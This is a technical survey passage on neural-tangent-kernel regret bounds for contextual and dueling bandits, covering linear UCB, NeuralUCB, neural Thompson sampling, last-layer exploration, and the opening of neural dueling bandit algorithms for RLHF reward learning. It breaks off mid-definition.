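# Neural-tangent-kernel regret bounds for neural dueling bandits and neural preference models

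## Learning a reward function from comparisons

A dueling bandit is a sequential decision problem in which a learner repeatedly compares two options and observes only which one wins. The contextual version adds information that changes from round to round, such as a user's latest question. The setting suits applications where people compare things more easily than they score them, such as search ranking, film recommendation, and language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two language model answers, and developers use those choices to fit a reward model, which is a network that gives each answer a number.

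Yue and Joachims posed the dueling problem in 2009, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) dates the contextual version to Dudík and colleagues in 2015. Most of the theory since then has assumed that reward is a linear function of known features. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption, estimated the reward with a neural network, and still proved regret bounds. Their proofs rely on older results about linear bandits and on the theory of very wide networks.

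### One round, with five answers

Suppose a user asks a question and a language model drafts five answers, A to E. For each answer, the learner has a feature vector $x$ that describes both the question and the answer. An unknown reward function $f$ assigns the five answers 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.0. The learner shows the user B and C, then records a 1 if the user picks B and a 0 if the user picks C. The next question has its own candidate answers.

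The Bradley-Terry-Luce model connects the hidden rewards to the visible choice. It sets the probability that the first option wins to

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{e^{f(x_1)}}{e^{f(x_1)}+e^{f(x_2)}} = \sigma\big(f(x_1)-f(x_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

So B beats C with probability $\sigma(0.4)\approx 0.60$, and A beats E with probability $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$. These probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so no amount of preference data would reveal whether 10 had been added to all five.

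The same formula can also come from random errors in the user's judgment. In *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) assume that the user perceives each reward with an independent random error and chooses the option with the larger perceived reward. Errors from a Gumbel distribution (a standard distribution for extreme values) yield exactly the sigmoid, while Gaussian errors yield a similar model, the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Both models place every option on a single scale, so they cannot represent a user who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

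When one option is much better than the other, a duel between them carries little information about the size of the reward gap. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a tie, about 0.105 at a gap of 2, and below 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so gaps of 10 and 11 are almost indistinguishable in the data. The link-curvature constant $\kappa$ is the smallest slope over the gaps that can occur, and the regret bounds for preference feedback grow as $\kappa$ shrinks.

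### What a regret bound guarantees

Regret measures the reward lost by not showing the best option $x_t^*$. Two versions are common:

$$r_t^{\text{avg}} = f(x_t^*) - \tfrac12\big(f(x_{t,1})+f(x_{t,2})\big), \qquad r_t^{\text{weak}} = f(x_t^*) - \max\{f(x_{t,1}), f(x_{t,2})\}.$$

Showing B and C gives an average regret of 0.6 and a weak regret of 0.4. Showing A and E gives a weak regret of zero, because A is the best answer, but an average regret of 1.0. Average regret reaches zero only when both options are as good as A, and then the user is equally likely to choose either, so the learner gains no information. A learner with low average regret therefore has to gradually stop showing informative comparisons.

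The cumulative regret $R_T$ is the sum of the losses over $T$ rounds, and it is sublinear if $R_T/T$ tends to zero. A typical theorem shows that $R_T \le C\sqrt T$ with probability at least 0.95. Under this bound, the mean loss per round after 10,000 rounds is at most $C/100$. Verma and colleagues interpret sublinear regret as meaning that the policy eventually recommends only the best option, which is slightly stronger than the definition implies. For example, a learner that shows a terrible pair at every square-numbered round (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) and only the best option in all other rounds still has regret of order $\sqrt T$.

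The constant in a $C\sqrt{T}$ bound also matters, because with rewards between −1 and 1, regret over $T$ rounds can't exceed $2T$. A bound with $C=500$ therefore adds no information until $T$ passes 62,500. Low regret doesn't guarantee that the estimated reward is accurate on answers the learner has stopped showing, which is a problem if the aim is a reward model rather than good recommendations.

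Weak regret never exceeds average regret, so an upper bound on average regret applies to both. The choice of definition can still change the exponent on $T$. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) measures loss by the Borda score (an option's average chance of beating the others) and proves that no algorithm can do better than order $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$.

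### The linear case

Start with the easier problem in which the learner shows one option and sees its reward $y$ plus noise, and the reward is linear: $f(x)=\theta_*^\top x$ for some unknown vector $\theta_*$ of $d$ numbers. The neural proofs follow the argument for this case almost step by step, so it is worth having in full. The learner keeps a matrix of past features and a regularized least-squares estimate:

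$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t} y_s x_s .$$

The penalty $\lambda>0$ keeps the matrix invertible before the data cover every direction. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round and for every $x$,

$$|x^\top\hat\theta_t - x^\top\theta_*| \le \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}, \qquad \sqrt{\beta_t} = R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

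Here $R$ is the noise level, $S$ bounds the length of $\theta_*$, and $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$. The right-hand side is the confidence width. $\theta_*$ lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is longer in directions with less data. With $\lambda=1$ and 99 past options that all had features $(1,0)$, the norm $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$ is 0.1 for another $(1,0)$ and 1 for $(0,1)$. The hard part is proving that the bound holds in every round. The learner's choices depend on noise in earlier rounds, so textbook regression intervals, which treat the inputs as fixed, do not apply.

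Optimism turns the ellipsoid into a decision rule: choose the option whose reward would be highest under the most favourable parameter $\tilde\theta_t$ that the ellipsoid still allows. The regret proof is then short. The optimistic prediction for the chosen option is at least the true reward of the best option, so

$$r_t \le \tilde\theta_t^\top x_t - \theta_*^\top x_t \le 2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

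A round with large regret is thus one in which the learner was very uncertain about the option it tried, and trying it removes some of that uncertainty. The determinant of $V_t$ limits how often this can happen. Each observation multiplies $\det V_t$ by exactly $1+\|x_t\|^2_{V_t^{-1}}$, but if the features have length at most $L$, the determinant is at most $(\lambda+TL^2/d)^d$. The squared widths, each capped at 1, therefore sum to at most $2d\log(1+TL^2/(\lambda d))$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the widths contributes a factor of order $\sqrt{T\,d\log T}$ to the regret bound, and $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ contributes another $\sqrt{d\log T}$, so the bound is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. One factor $\sqrt d$ comes from the size of the ellipsoid and the other from the number of separate directions in which the learner can be uncertain.

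Thompson sampling replaces the optimistic search with a random draw. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) analyses a version in which the learner draws a parameter from a Gaussian centred at $\hat\theta_t$, with covariance proportional to $V_t^{-1}$, and plays the option that is best under the draw. The draw varies more in uncertain directions, so the learner explores them. The regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, or $d\sqrt{T\log N}$ with $N$ options if that is smaller. The first bound is a factor of $\sqrt d$ worse than the optimistic method's, but the computation is easier. Optimizing jointly over the ellipsoid and the options is NP-hard in general, whereas Thompson sampling only has to maximize a linear function over the options after each draw.

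Comparison data depend only on reward differences, so the contrast $z = x_1 - x_2$ replaces $x$ in the matrix, and a maximum-likelihood fit of the sigmoid model, which has no closed-form solution, replaces least squares. The learner must also choose a pair of options. Verma and colleagues first take the option with the highest estimated reward, then choose the second by optimism or Thompson sampling, using a confidence width for the reward difference between the two.

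The regret rates for direct reward feedback carry over to comparisons. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, gave algorithms with regret of order $d\sqrt T$ and $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ for $K$ options per round, and showed that no method can beat order $\sqrt{dT}$. Other papers give a higher lower bound. For example, *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024), which states the problem in terms of a prompt and two responses, cites $d\sqrt T$. These lower bounds can both be right because they depend on which feature vectors are allowed. Bengs and colleagues derived $\sqrt{dT}$ for feature vectors of length at most 1 and $d\sqrt T$ when only the individual coordinates have that limit. They proved both bounds for weak regret, so using this more lenient definition does not make the problem easier in the worst case.

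### From a network to a linear model

The learner is not given features in which a person's taste is linear. However, the linear theory also works with a fixed feature map $\phi$. *Federated Linear Dueling Bandits* (2025) writes the reward as $\theta^\top\phi(x)$, and every step above still holds with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$, as long as $\phi$ does not change. The neural proofs take $\phi$ from the network itself.

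Let $h(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $g(x;\theta)$ be its gradient, the list of derivatives of that output with respect to every weight. Near the starting weights $\theta_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$h(x;\theta) \approx h(x;\theta_0) + g(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is a linear model with parameter $\theta-\theta_0$ and gradient features $g(x;\theta_0)$. It is linear in the weights but can be as nonlinear in $x$ as the gradients are.

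The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two such gradients, $K(x,x')=g(x;\theta)^\top g(x';\theta)$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it because it governs how a training example affects predictions elsewhere. Under gradient descent with very small steps,

$$\frac{d}{dt}h(x;\theta_t) = -\sum_i K_t(x,x_i)\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial h(x_i)} .$$

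If training raises the predicted reward of answer B, it changes the predicted reward of every other answer in proportion to the kernel $K_t$ between that answer and B. In a finite-width network, $K_t$ depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel converges at initialization to a deterministic limit and then stays constant over any bounded period of training, provided that the total size of the training signal stays bounded. The network then follows the same training path as a kernel method. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) therefore suggests studying the kernel method, whose optimization problem is convex, and applying the conclusions to the wide network.

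A wide network's kernel barely changes during training because, with many units, each weight needs to move only a little to change the output a lot. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured this on networks with three hidden layers of $n$ units, trained for $2^{17}$ steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change in the weights fell as $1/\sqrt n$ in the first and last layers and as $1/n$ in the layers between. The change in the kernel scaled closer to $1/n$ than to the $1/\sqrt n$ bound from their theory. However, 128 images are very easy for a wide network to fit.

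### Lazy training by hand

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the phenomenon its name. Any smooth model tracks its linear approximation for the first few steps. Training is lazy if the two paths stay close until training stops. For squared loss with target $y^*$ they derived a sufficient condition at the starting weights:

$$\|h-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h\|}{\|Dh\|^2} \ll 1,$$

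where $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives in the weights. In words, the model can close the gap to the target before its own gradient has had time to turn.

A model with two weights can be compared with its linearization. Let $h=\alpha ab$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Training starts at $a=1$, $b=0$, and the target is 1. The output starts at zero and its gradient, $(\alpha b,\alpha a)$, starts at $(0,\alpha)$, so the linearized model is $\alpha b$. Training the linearized model changes only $b$, which ends at $1/\alpha$. For the true model, gradient descent with tiny steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant at 1, because the terms in its derivative cancel. Combining this with $\alpha ab=1$ gives the end point exactly.

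| | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights $(a,b)$, true model | (1.272, 0.786) | (1.00005, 0.0100) |
| Final weights $(a,b)$, linearized model | (1, 1) | (1, 0.01) |
| Tangent kernel at the end, relative to the start | 2.24 | 1.0002 |
| Left-hand side of the condition | 1 | 0.01 |

Both versions fit the target perfectly. The linear model describes how the weights reached that fit very well when $\alpha=100$ and poorly when $\alpha=1$. The difference is harmless here because $a$ and $b$ only appear as a product. In a real network, a weight like $a$ sits in an inner layer and helps determine which inputs activate a unit. When it moves, the network's features change, and the linear approximation cannot represent that change.

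The example has only two weights, so laziness cannot depend on size alone. Chizat and colleagues attribute it to scale, together with an initial output near zero. For a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units whose sum is multiplied by $\alpha(m)$, they bound the left-hand side of the condition by a multiple of $m^{-1/2}+1/(m\,\alpha(m))$. If $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$, both terms vanish as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. If $\alpha(m)=1/m$, the second term stays constant, and the features still change during training in the infinite-width limit. The bandit proofs use the lazy scaling and a symmetric arrangement of the initial weights that makes the network's initial output exactly zero.

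### The norm of a reward function

Once the features are frozen, some reward functions require larger weights than others. Each kernel defines a space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains the weighted sums of the kernel's similarity curves $K(x_i,\cdot)$ and their limits. The norm of a function in this space is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it from the kernel's features. Functions that give similar rewards to inputs with high kernel similarity have small norms.

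Fitting rewards $\mathbf f$ on a finite set of inputs with kernel matrix $\mathbf H$ requires a norm of at least $\sqrt{\mathbf f^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf f}$. For example, if two answers have kernel values of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other, fitting rewards $(1,1)$ requires a norm of about 1.03, while fitting $(1,-1)$ requires about 4.47. If the kernel value between the two answers rises to 0.999, fitting $(1,-1)$ requires about 44.7.

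Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, used this quantity to extend the linear theory to neural networks. They proved that if the network is wide enough and the kernel matrix is invertible, some weight vector $\theta^*$ within $\sqrt{2\,\mathbf f^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf f}/\sqrt m$ of $\theta_0$ satisfies $f(x)=g(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta^*-\theta_0)$ exactly on all the inputs the learner will meet. Their only assumption about the reward is that it is bounded. However, the norm in the numerator of that distance bound takes the place of $S$ in the regret bound, so the regret bound is large when the reward differs greatly between inputs that the kernel treats as similar.

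Applying the linear theorem directly to gradient features also fails because the bound grows with the number of features, $d$, and a network has one feature per weight. A network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units has just over a million weights, so at 10,000 rounds $d\sqrt T$ is about 100 million, while the largest possible loss is 20,000. The neural bounds avoid this problem by replacing $d$ with an effective dimension, which counts only the directions that the data cover.

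The remaining step replaces the network with its linear model. Verma and colleagues bound the error of that step by a quantity that vanishes as the network widens, and they present the resulting confidence width as a guarantee on the reward models in RLHF. Early experiments disagree about how well linear models describe practical networks. Lee and colleagues found close agreement between trained networks and their linearizations, including for a wide residual network used in image recognition. Chizat and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks for images performed worse when forced to train lazily, no better than some classical linear methods, and concluded that laziness probably does not explain why deep learning works. Zhou and colleagues list their reliance on tangent-kernel theory as a limitation. The regret theorems hold for the networks they describe, but it is still unclear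 which training runs of real reward models, if any, are described by a linear model in the starting gradients.

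## Confidence bounds built from network gradients when rewards are numbers

Suppose the user gives one answer a numerical score instead of comparing two. The learner then sees the reward plus noise, as in the linear case, and the only new difficulty is that a neural network models the reward. Zhou and colleagues solved this problem with NeuralUCB (UCB is short for upper confidence bound).

### The NeuralUCB algorithm

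In each of $T$ rounds the learner sees $N$ options, chooses one, and observes $y_t = f(x_t)$ plus noise, where $f$ lies between 0 and 1. Its network has $L$ layers of weights and $m$ units in each hidden layer:

$$h(x;\theta)=\sqrt m\,W_L\,\rho\big(W_{L-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x))\big),\qquad \rho(u)=\max\{u,0\}.$$

The starting weights $\theta_0$ are random but symmetric. Each hidden layer consists of two identical halves with no connections between them, and the output layer gives the two halves opposite signs. The learner duplicates every input as $(x,x)/\sqrt2$, so both halves receive the same input and their outputs cancel exactly. The network therefore starts by predicting zero everywhere, but it already has usable gradient features because changing a weight in one half affects only that half's output, which keeps the gradients from canceling.

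After each round the learner returns to $\theta_0$ and runs $J$ steps of gradient descent on

$$\tfrac12\sum_{s}\big(h(x_s;\theta)-y_s\big)^2+\tfrac{m\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

Unlike ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, this penalty pulls them towards their starting values. The factor $m$ suits the lazy scaling, in which moving the weights a distance of about $1/\sqrt m$ can be enough to fit the scores. With this factor, the penalty on such a move does not depend on the width.

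To measure uncertainty, the learner treats the gradient as a feature vector. With $\theta_t$ for the weights in use during round $t$, it keeps the matrix

$$Z_t=\lambda I+\frac1m\sum_{s<t}g(x_s;\theta_s)\,g(x_s;\theta_s)^\top$$

and gives each option the score

$$U_t(x)=h(x;\theta_t)+\gamma_t\sqrt{g(x;\theta_t)^\top Z_t^{-1}g(x;\theta_t)/m}.$$

The algorithm chooses the option with the highest score. If $\gamma_t=1$, an answer with a predicted reward of 0.60 and a square-root term of 0.20 beats one with a predicted reward of 0.70 and a square-root term of 0.05, by 0.80 to 0.75. After the user rates the chosen answer, the bonus shrinks for that answer and for others with similar gradients.

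In the theorem, $\gamma_t$ is the factor $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ from the linear case plus corrections for finite width and incomplete training. It includes a number $S$ that must be at least $\sqrt{2\,\mathbf f^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf f}$, where $\mathbf f$ is the vector of true rewards and $\mathbf H$ is the kernel matrix. The learner doesn't know this lower bound or the constants in the corrections. Zhou and colleagues used a constant $\gamma$ in their experiments and chose it by grid search.

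### From the network to the linear proof

The proof shows that the true reward is linear in the network's gradients at its initial weights $\theta_0$, and that training keeps the weights near $\theta_0$. The confidence bound for the linear model therefore also holds for the trained network. The proof also shows that the sum of the bonuses is bounded.

Over the whole run the learner meets $TN$ inputs. Put their starting gradients, divided by $\sqrt m$, into the columns of a matrix $\mathbf G$ with one row for each of the $p$ weights. A linear function of the gradients that matches every reward is a solution of $TN$ equations in $p$ unknowns. If the columns are linearly independent, the shortest solution is

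$$\theta^*-\theta_0=\mathbf G(\mathbf G^\top\mathbf G)^{-1}\mathbf f/\sqrt m .$$

The columns are independent because the network is wide. As $m$ grows, $\mathbf G^\top\mathbf G$ approaches $\mathbf H$, which is invertible by assumption. Once they differ by at most half the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf H$, the matrix $\mathbf G^\top\mathbf G$ is at least $\mathbf H/2$. The squared length of the solution is then at most $2\,\mathbf f^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf f/m$.

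Zhou and colleagues call the invertibility assumption mild, since it holds if no two inputs are parallel. Repeating an input in a later round violates it, because $\mathbf H$ then has two equal rows, so the argument works only if each distinct input is counted once. The vector $\theta^*$ fits the rewards of the listed inputs but may not fit the reward of any other input, so it is not a true parameter of the user's taste.

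The bound on weight movement relies on the zero starting output. The loss at $\theta_0$ is half the sum of the squared scores, which is at most $t/2$ if the scores lie between −1 and 1. For the linearized network, gradient descent with small steps only lowers the loss, so the penalty also stays below $t/2$ and the weights move by at most $\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$. The real network's weights stay within the same distance of the linearized ones, which gives

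$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)} .$$

Earlier results on wide networks apply when the weights are within a distance $\tau$ of their initial values. Ignoring depth and logarithmic factors, these results bound the error of the linear approximation by a multiple of $\tau^{4/3}\sqrt m$ and the relative change in the gradient by a multiple of $\tau^{1/3}$. Substituting $\tau=2\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$ makes both bounds proportional to $m^{-1/6}$, so halving either one takes a network 64 times as wide.

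The linear theorem requires one feature map and one parameter for all rounds. Regression on $g(x;\theta_0)/\sqrt m$ has both, and the parameter $\sqrt m(\theta^*-\theta_0)$ has length at most $S$. The theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore gives an ellipsoid around the regression estimate that contains this parameter. The algorithm itself uses trained weights, and gradients that change from round to round. Since both stay close to their counterparts in the regression, a slightly larger ellipsoid around the trained weights still contains $\theta^*$:

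$$\|\theta^*-\theta_t\|_{Z_t}\le\gamma_t/\sqrt m .$$

The optimism argument then works as before, and the regret of a round is at most

$$2\gamma_t\min\big\{\|g(x_t;\theta_t)/\sqrt m\|_{Z_t^{-1}},\,1\big\}$$

plus errors proportional to $m^{-1/6}$.

It remains to add up the bonuses. As in the linear case, the squared widths, each capped at 1, sum to at most $2\log(\det Z_T/\det\lambda I)$. Bounding this determinant by its number of rows would bring $p$ back into the result. Zhou and colleagues avoid this with the identity

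$$\det(I+\mathbf G\mathbf G^\top/\lambda)=\det(I+\mathbf G^\top\mathbf G/\lambda),$$

which replaces a $p\times p$ matrix with one of size $TN\times TN$ at any width. For a wide network the new matrix is close to $I+\mathbf H/\lambda$. This step also adds the gradients of all the options that the learner declined. That makes the bound looser, but the result depends only on the inputs and not on the learner's choices.

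### Effective dimension and the regret bound

The effective dimension is this log-determinant divided by a logarithm:

$$\tilde d=\frac{\log\det(I+\mathbf H/\lambda)}{\log(1+TN/\lambda)} .$$

An eigenvalue $\mu$ of $\mathbf H$ adds $\log(1+\mu/\lambda)$ to the numerator, so directions with $\mu$ far below $\lambda$ add little. With 100 inputs, $\lambda=1$, and a kernel value of 1 between each input and itself, $\tilde d=1$ if all the inputs are identical. If they form five groups of 20, with a kernel value of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, $\tilde d\approx3.3$. If the kernel value is 0 between every two inputs, $\tilde d\approx15$. The effective dimension rises with the variety of the inputs but does not count directions exactly. For a kernel with $d$ features and feature vectors of length at most 1, it never exceeds $d$.

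Some papers omit the division, which makes their effective dimension about 10.6 times larger when $TN=40{,}000$ and $\lambda=1$. In the kernel literature, the information gain is half the log-determinant, maximized over all datasets of a given size.

Write $\ell=\log(1+TN/\lambda)$ and let $R$ be the noise level. If the network is wide enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T\le 3\sqrt{T(\tilde d\,\ell+2)}\Big[R\sqrt{\tilde d\,\ell+2+2\log(1/\delta)}+2\sqrt\lambda\,S+E_J\Big]+1 .$$

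The term $E_J=(\lambda+CTL)\,(1-\lambda/(TL))^{J/2}\sqrt{T/\lambda}$, where $C$ is a constant, is the error from stopping gradient descent after $J$ steps. It is at most $\sqrt\lambda\,S$ if $J$ is of order $TL/\lambda$ times a logarithmic factor. With $T=10{,}000$ rounds, $L=3$ layers of weights and $\lambda=1$, $TL/\lambda$ is 30,000 steps per round, which is then multiplied by the logarithmic factor.

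With $R$ and $\lambda$ constant and logarithms omitted, the bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\tilde d\,T}\cdot\max\big\{\sqrt{\tilde d},\ \sqrt{\mathbf f^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf f}\big\}.$$

The usual summary of the regret bound, $\tilde d\sqrt T$, holds only if the kernel norm $\sqrt{\mathbf f^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf f}$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\tilde d}$. (In one version of the bound, Zhou and colleagues omit the square on this norm under the root, which understates its effect when it is larger than 1.) If each input's reward were random and unrelated to the others, $\mathbf f^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf f$ would be at least of order $TN/L$, and the bound would exceed $T$, the largest regret possible.

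The same proof technique gives a comparable bound for a simpler algorithm that never trains the network and instead fits a linear model to the gradient features at $\theta_0$. Zhou and colleagues ran both algorithms on three artificial reward functions and four classification datasets, and the trained network had lower regret. Their networks had widths of 20 and 100, for which $m^{-1/6}$ is 0.61 and 0.46, so the errors that vanish in the proof as width grows had shrunk little. The bound doesn't predict an advantage from training. The advantage likely comes from the features changing during training, which the proof counts only as an error.

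### Thompson sampling with a network

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, keep the network, the anchored loss and the gradient matrix, and change the way the learner selects an option. For each option it draws a reward from a Gaussian with mean $h(x;\theta_t)$ and standard deviation $\nu\sigma_t(x)$, where

$$\sigma_t^2(x)=\lambda\,g(x;\theta_t)^\top Z_t^{-1}g(x;\theta_t)/m ,$$

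and chooses the option with the highest draw. The constant $\nu$ controls the amount of exploration, as $\gamma_t$ does in NeuralUCB. Linear Thompson sampling draws a whole parameter vector, whereas this method draws one number per option. It still needs the matrix to compute $\sigma_t$.

The proof needs an extra argument because the draw for the best option may fall below its true reward, so optimism no longer holds in every round. Zhang and colleagues show that if the network's estimates are within their confidence widths, the draw exceeds the true reward with probability at least $1/(4e\sqrt\pi)\approx0.05$, up to an approximation error $\epsilon(m)$. They call an option saturated if its regret is large compared with its width, more precisely if it is at least

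$$(1+c_t)\,\nu\sigma_t(x)+2\epsilon(m),\qquad c_t=\sqrt{4\log t+2\log N}.$$

With high probability, no draw lies more than $c_t$ standard deviations from its mean. Then, if the best option's draw is high, no saturated option can outscore it. The learner therefore has at least about a 5% chance of choosing an unsaturated option, whose regret is at most a multiple of its width. This bounds each round's expected regret by a multiple of the chosen option's expected width, plus small terms. A martingale inequality, which controls sums whose terms depend on earlier outcomes, extends the bound to actual regret. The log-determinant argument then bounds the sum of the widths.

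The regret is again of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$ when the kernel norm is small, with an extra factor of order $\sqrt{\log T+\log N}$ because the learner compares $N$ random draws. The network error $\epsilon(m)$ adds to the bound in every round, so the width $m$ must be large enough to keep $T\epsilon(m)$ small. Zhang and colleagues used 100 units in their experiments and acknowledge that the theory requires far more.

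When rewards reached the learner in batches, Zhang and colleagues found that regret rose more slowly with batch size for Thompson sampling than for NeuralUCB. Between updates, NeuralUCB always makes the same choice in the same situation, while Thompson sampling's random draws vary the choice.

### The size of the gradient matrix

Take a network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. It has $20\cdot50+50^2+50=3{,}550$ weights, so the gradient matrix has $3{,}550^2$ entries.

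| | Two layers of 50 units | Two layers of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3,550 | 1,021,000 |
| Entries in the full gradient matrix | 12.6 million | 1.04 trillion |
| Entries on its diagonal | 3,550 | 1,021,000 |
| Entries in a matrix of last-layer features | 2,500 | 1,000,000 |

The full matrix for the smaller network takes about 100 megabytes, which one computer can handle, although the learner has to use its inverse for every option in every round. The number of entries grows with the fourth power of the width, and long inputs also increase it. Zhou and colleagues turned a set of handwritten digits into a bandit problem with ten options, each with 7,840 input features. A single hidden layer of 100 units then had 784,100 weights, so the full matrix would have had more than 600 billion entries. Zhou and colleagues kept only the diagonal for the classification datasets, and Zhang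 and colleagues did the same.

Keeping only the matrix's diagonal ignores correlations between weights. Suppose a model has two weights, $\lambda=1$, and the learner has tried 99 options with scaled gradient $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The full matrix gives a width of 0.1 to another such option and a width of 1 to an option with scaled gradient $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, a direction the data do not cover. The diagonal gives both options a width of 0.14. This makes the learner far too confident about the untested option, and the confidence theorem does not apply to the diagonal widths.

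Other methods avoid the matrix. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized OFU*, report that inverting it takes on the order of $p^{2.373}$ operations per round. Updating a stored inverse after each observation takes only on the order of $p^2$, but the learner must still store the matrix. For each option, their method takes gradient steps towards weights that raise the option's predicted reward without fitting the past data much worse. The bonus is the square root of the achievable increase, and the computation grows linearly with $p$. In a linear model with a suitable penalty, this bonus equals the usual width.

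*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Hung and Hsieh, 2022) adds a multiple of an option's predicted reward to the training objective, which favours weights that predict a high reward for that option. One version of the algorithm needs no matrix inverse, but it trains a separate set of weights for every option in every round. The methods in both papers save computation, but their regret bounds, of order $\sqrt T$, still rely on the lazy training of the tangent-kernel setting.

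### Exploring with the last layer only

Last-layer exploration, a common shortcut, treats the hidden layers as a fixed feature map and measures uncertainty only in the output weights. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) proves a regret bound for one version, Neural-LinUCB. Its last hidden layer turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x;w)$ of $d$ features, where $w$ denotes the hidden weights. After each round, the learner refits the output weights by regularized least squares and computes confidence widths from a $d\times d$ matrix of past features. It retrains the hidden layers only occasionally, every 100 rounds in the experiments.

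Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$R_T\lesssim d\sqrt T+\frac{T}{m^{1/6}}\,L^3d^{5/2}\,\mathcal E,\qquad \mathcal E=\sqrt{(\mathbf f-\hat{\mathbf f})^\top\mathbf H^{-1}(\mathbf f-\hat{\mathbf f})},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf f}$ contains the network's predictions during the run. The term $d\sqrt T$ is the linear bound for $d$ known features, and the other term accounts for errors in the features. Suppose that the hidden layers give two answers almost the same features although users rate them very differently. Scores for one answer then shrink the width of the other, and the last-layer matrix does not register the mistake.

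At a fixed width, the error term grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound is not sublinear. Xu and colleagues note that a width of at least $T^3$ reduces the error term to order $\sqrt T$ if $\mathcal E$ stays bounded. For 10,000 rounds, that is a trillion units per layer. NeuralUCB's analysis has similar error terms, including one of order $m^{-1/6}T^{8/3}$, a higher power of $T$ than in the last-layer bound. These terms are removed later in the proof by making the network wide enough.

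The assumption that $\mathcal E$ stays bounded is harder to justify than Xu and colleagues suggest. They compare it to NeuralUCB's assumption that $\mathbf f^\top\mathbf H^{-1}\mathbf f$ is bounded. However, that quantity depends only on the inputs and their rewards, whereas $\mathcal E$ also depends on the network's predictions during learning, including the poor ones in the early rounds.

The published algorithm also has a flaw at initialization, because its symmetric starting weights make every feature in $\phi$ zero. Least squares then returns zero output weights, so the training loss does not depend on the hidden layers and gradient descent never changes them. A working implementation has to break this symmetry.

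Xu and colleagues compared Neural-LinUCB with NeuralUCB on three classification datasets, using networks of width 2,000. Neural-LinUCB had lower regret and was faster, taking 783 seconds instead of 19,028 on one dataset and running about 2.6 and 3.5 times as fast on the other two. However, they ran NeuralUCB with a diagonal approximation of its gradient matrix, which they say may be a reason for its higher regret. The experiments therefore don't show whether Neural-LinUCB, which uses last-layer features, would still have lower regret than NeuralUCB with the full matrix that its theorem requires.

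## The same bounds when the learner sees only which option is preferred

When a user only picks the better of two answers, the learner has no numerical reward to fit, so least squares no longer applies. Verma and colleagues keep the NeuralUCB network, its zero starting output and its penalty for moving away from the starting weights, but change the training loss and how the learner picks what to show. Their neural dueling bandit (NDB) algorithms are NDB-UCB, which is optimistic, and NDB-TS, which uses Thompson sampling.

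### A leader and a challenger

Before round $t$, the learner trains the network to minimize a cross-entropy loss on the past duels:

$$\mathcal L_t(\theta)=-\frac1m\sum_{s<t}\log\sigma\big(\pm[h(x_{s,1};\theta)-h(x_{s,2};\theta)]\big)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 .$$

The sign is plus if the first option won and minus if the second did, so the loss falls when the network gives winners higher rewards than losers. Uncertainty now concerns pairs of options. For two options $x$ and $x'$, define

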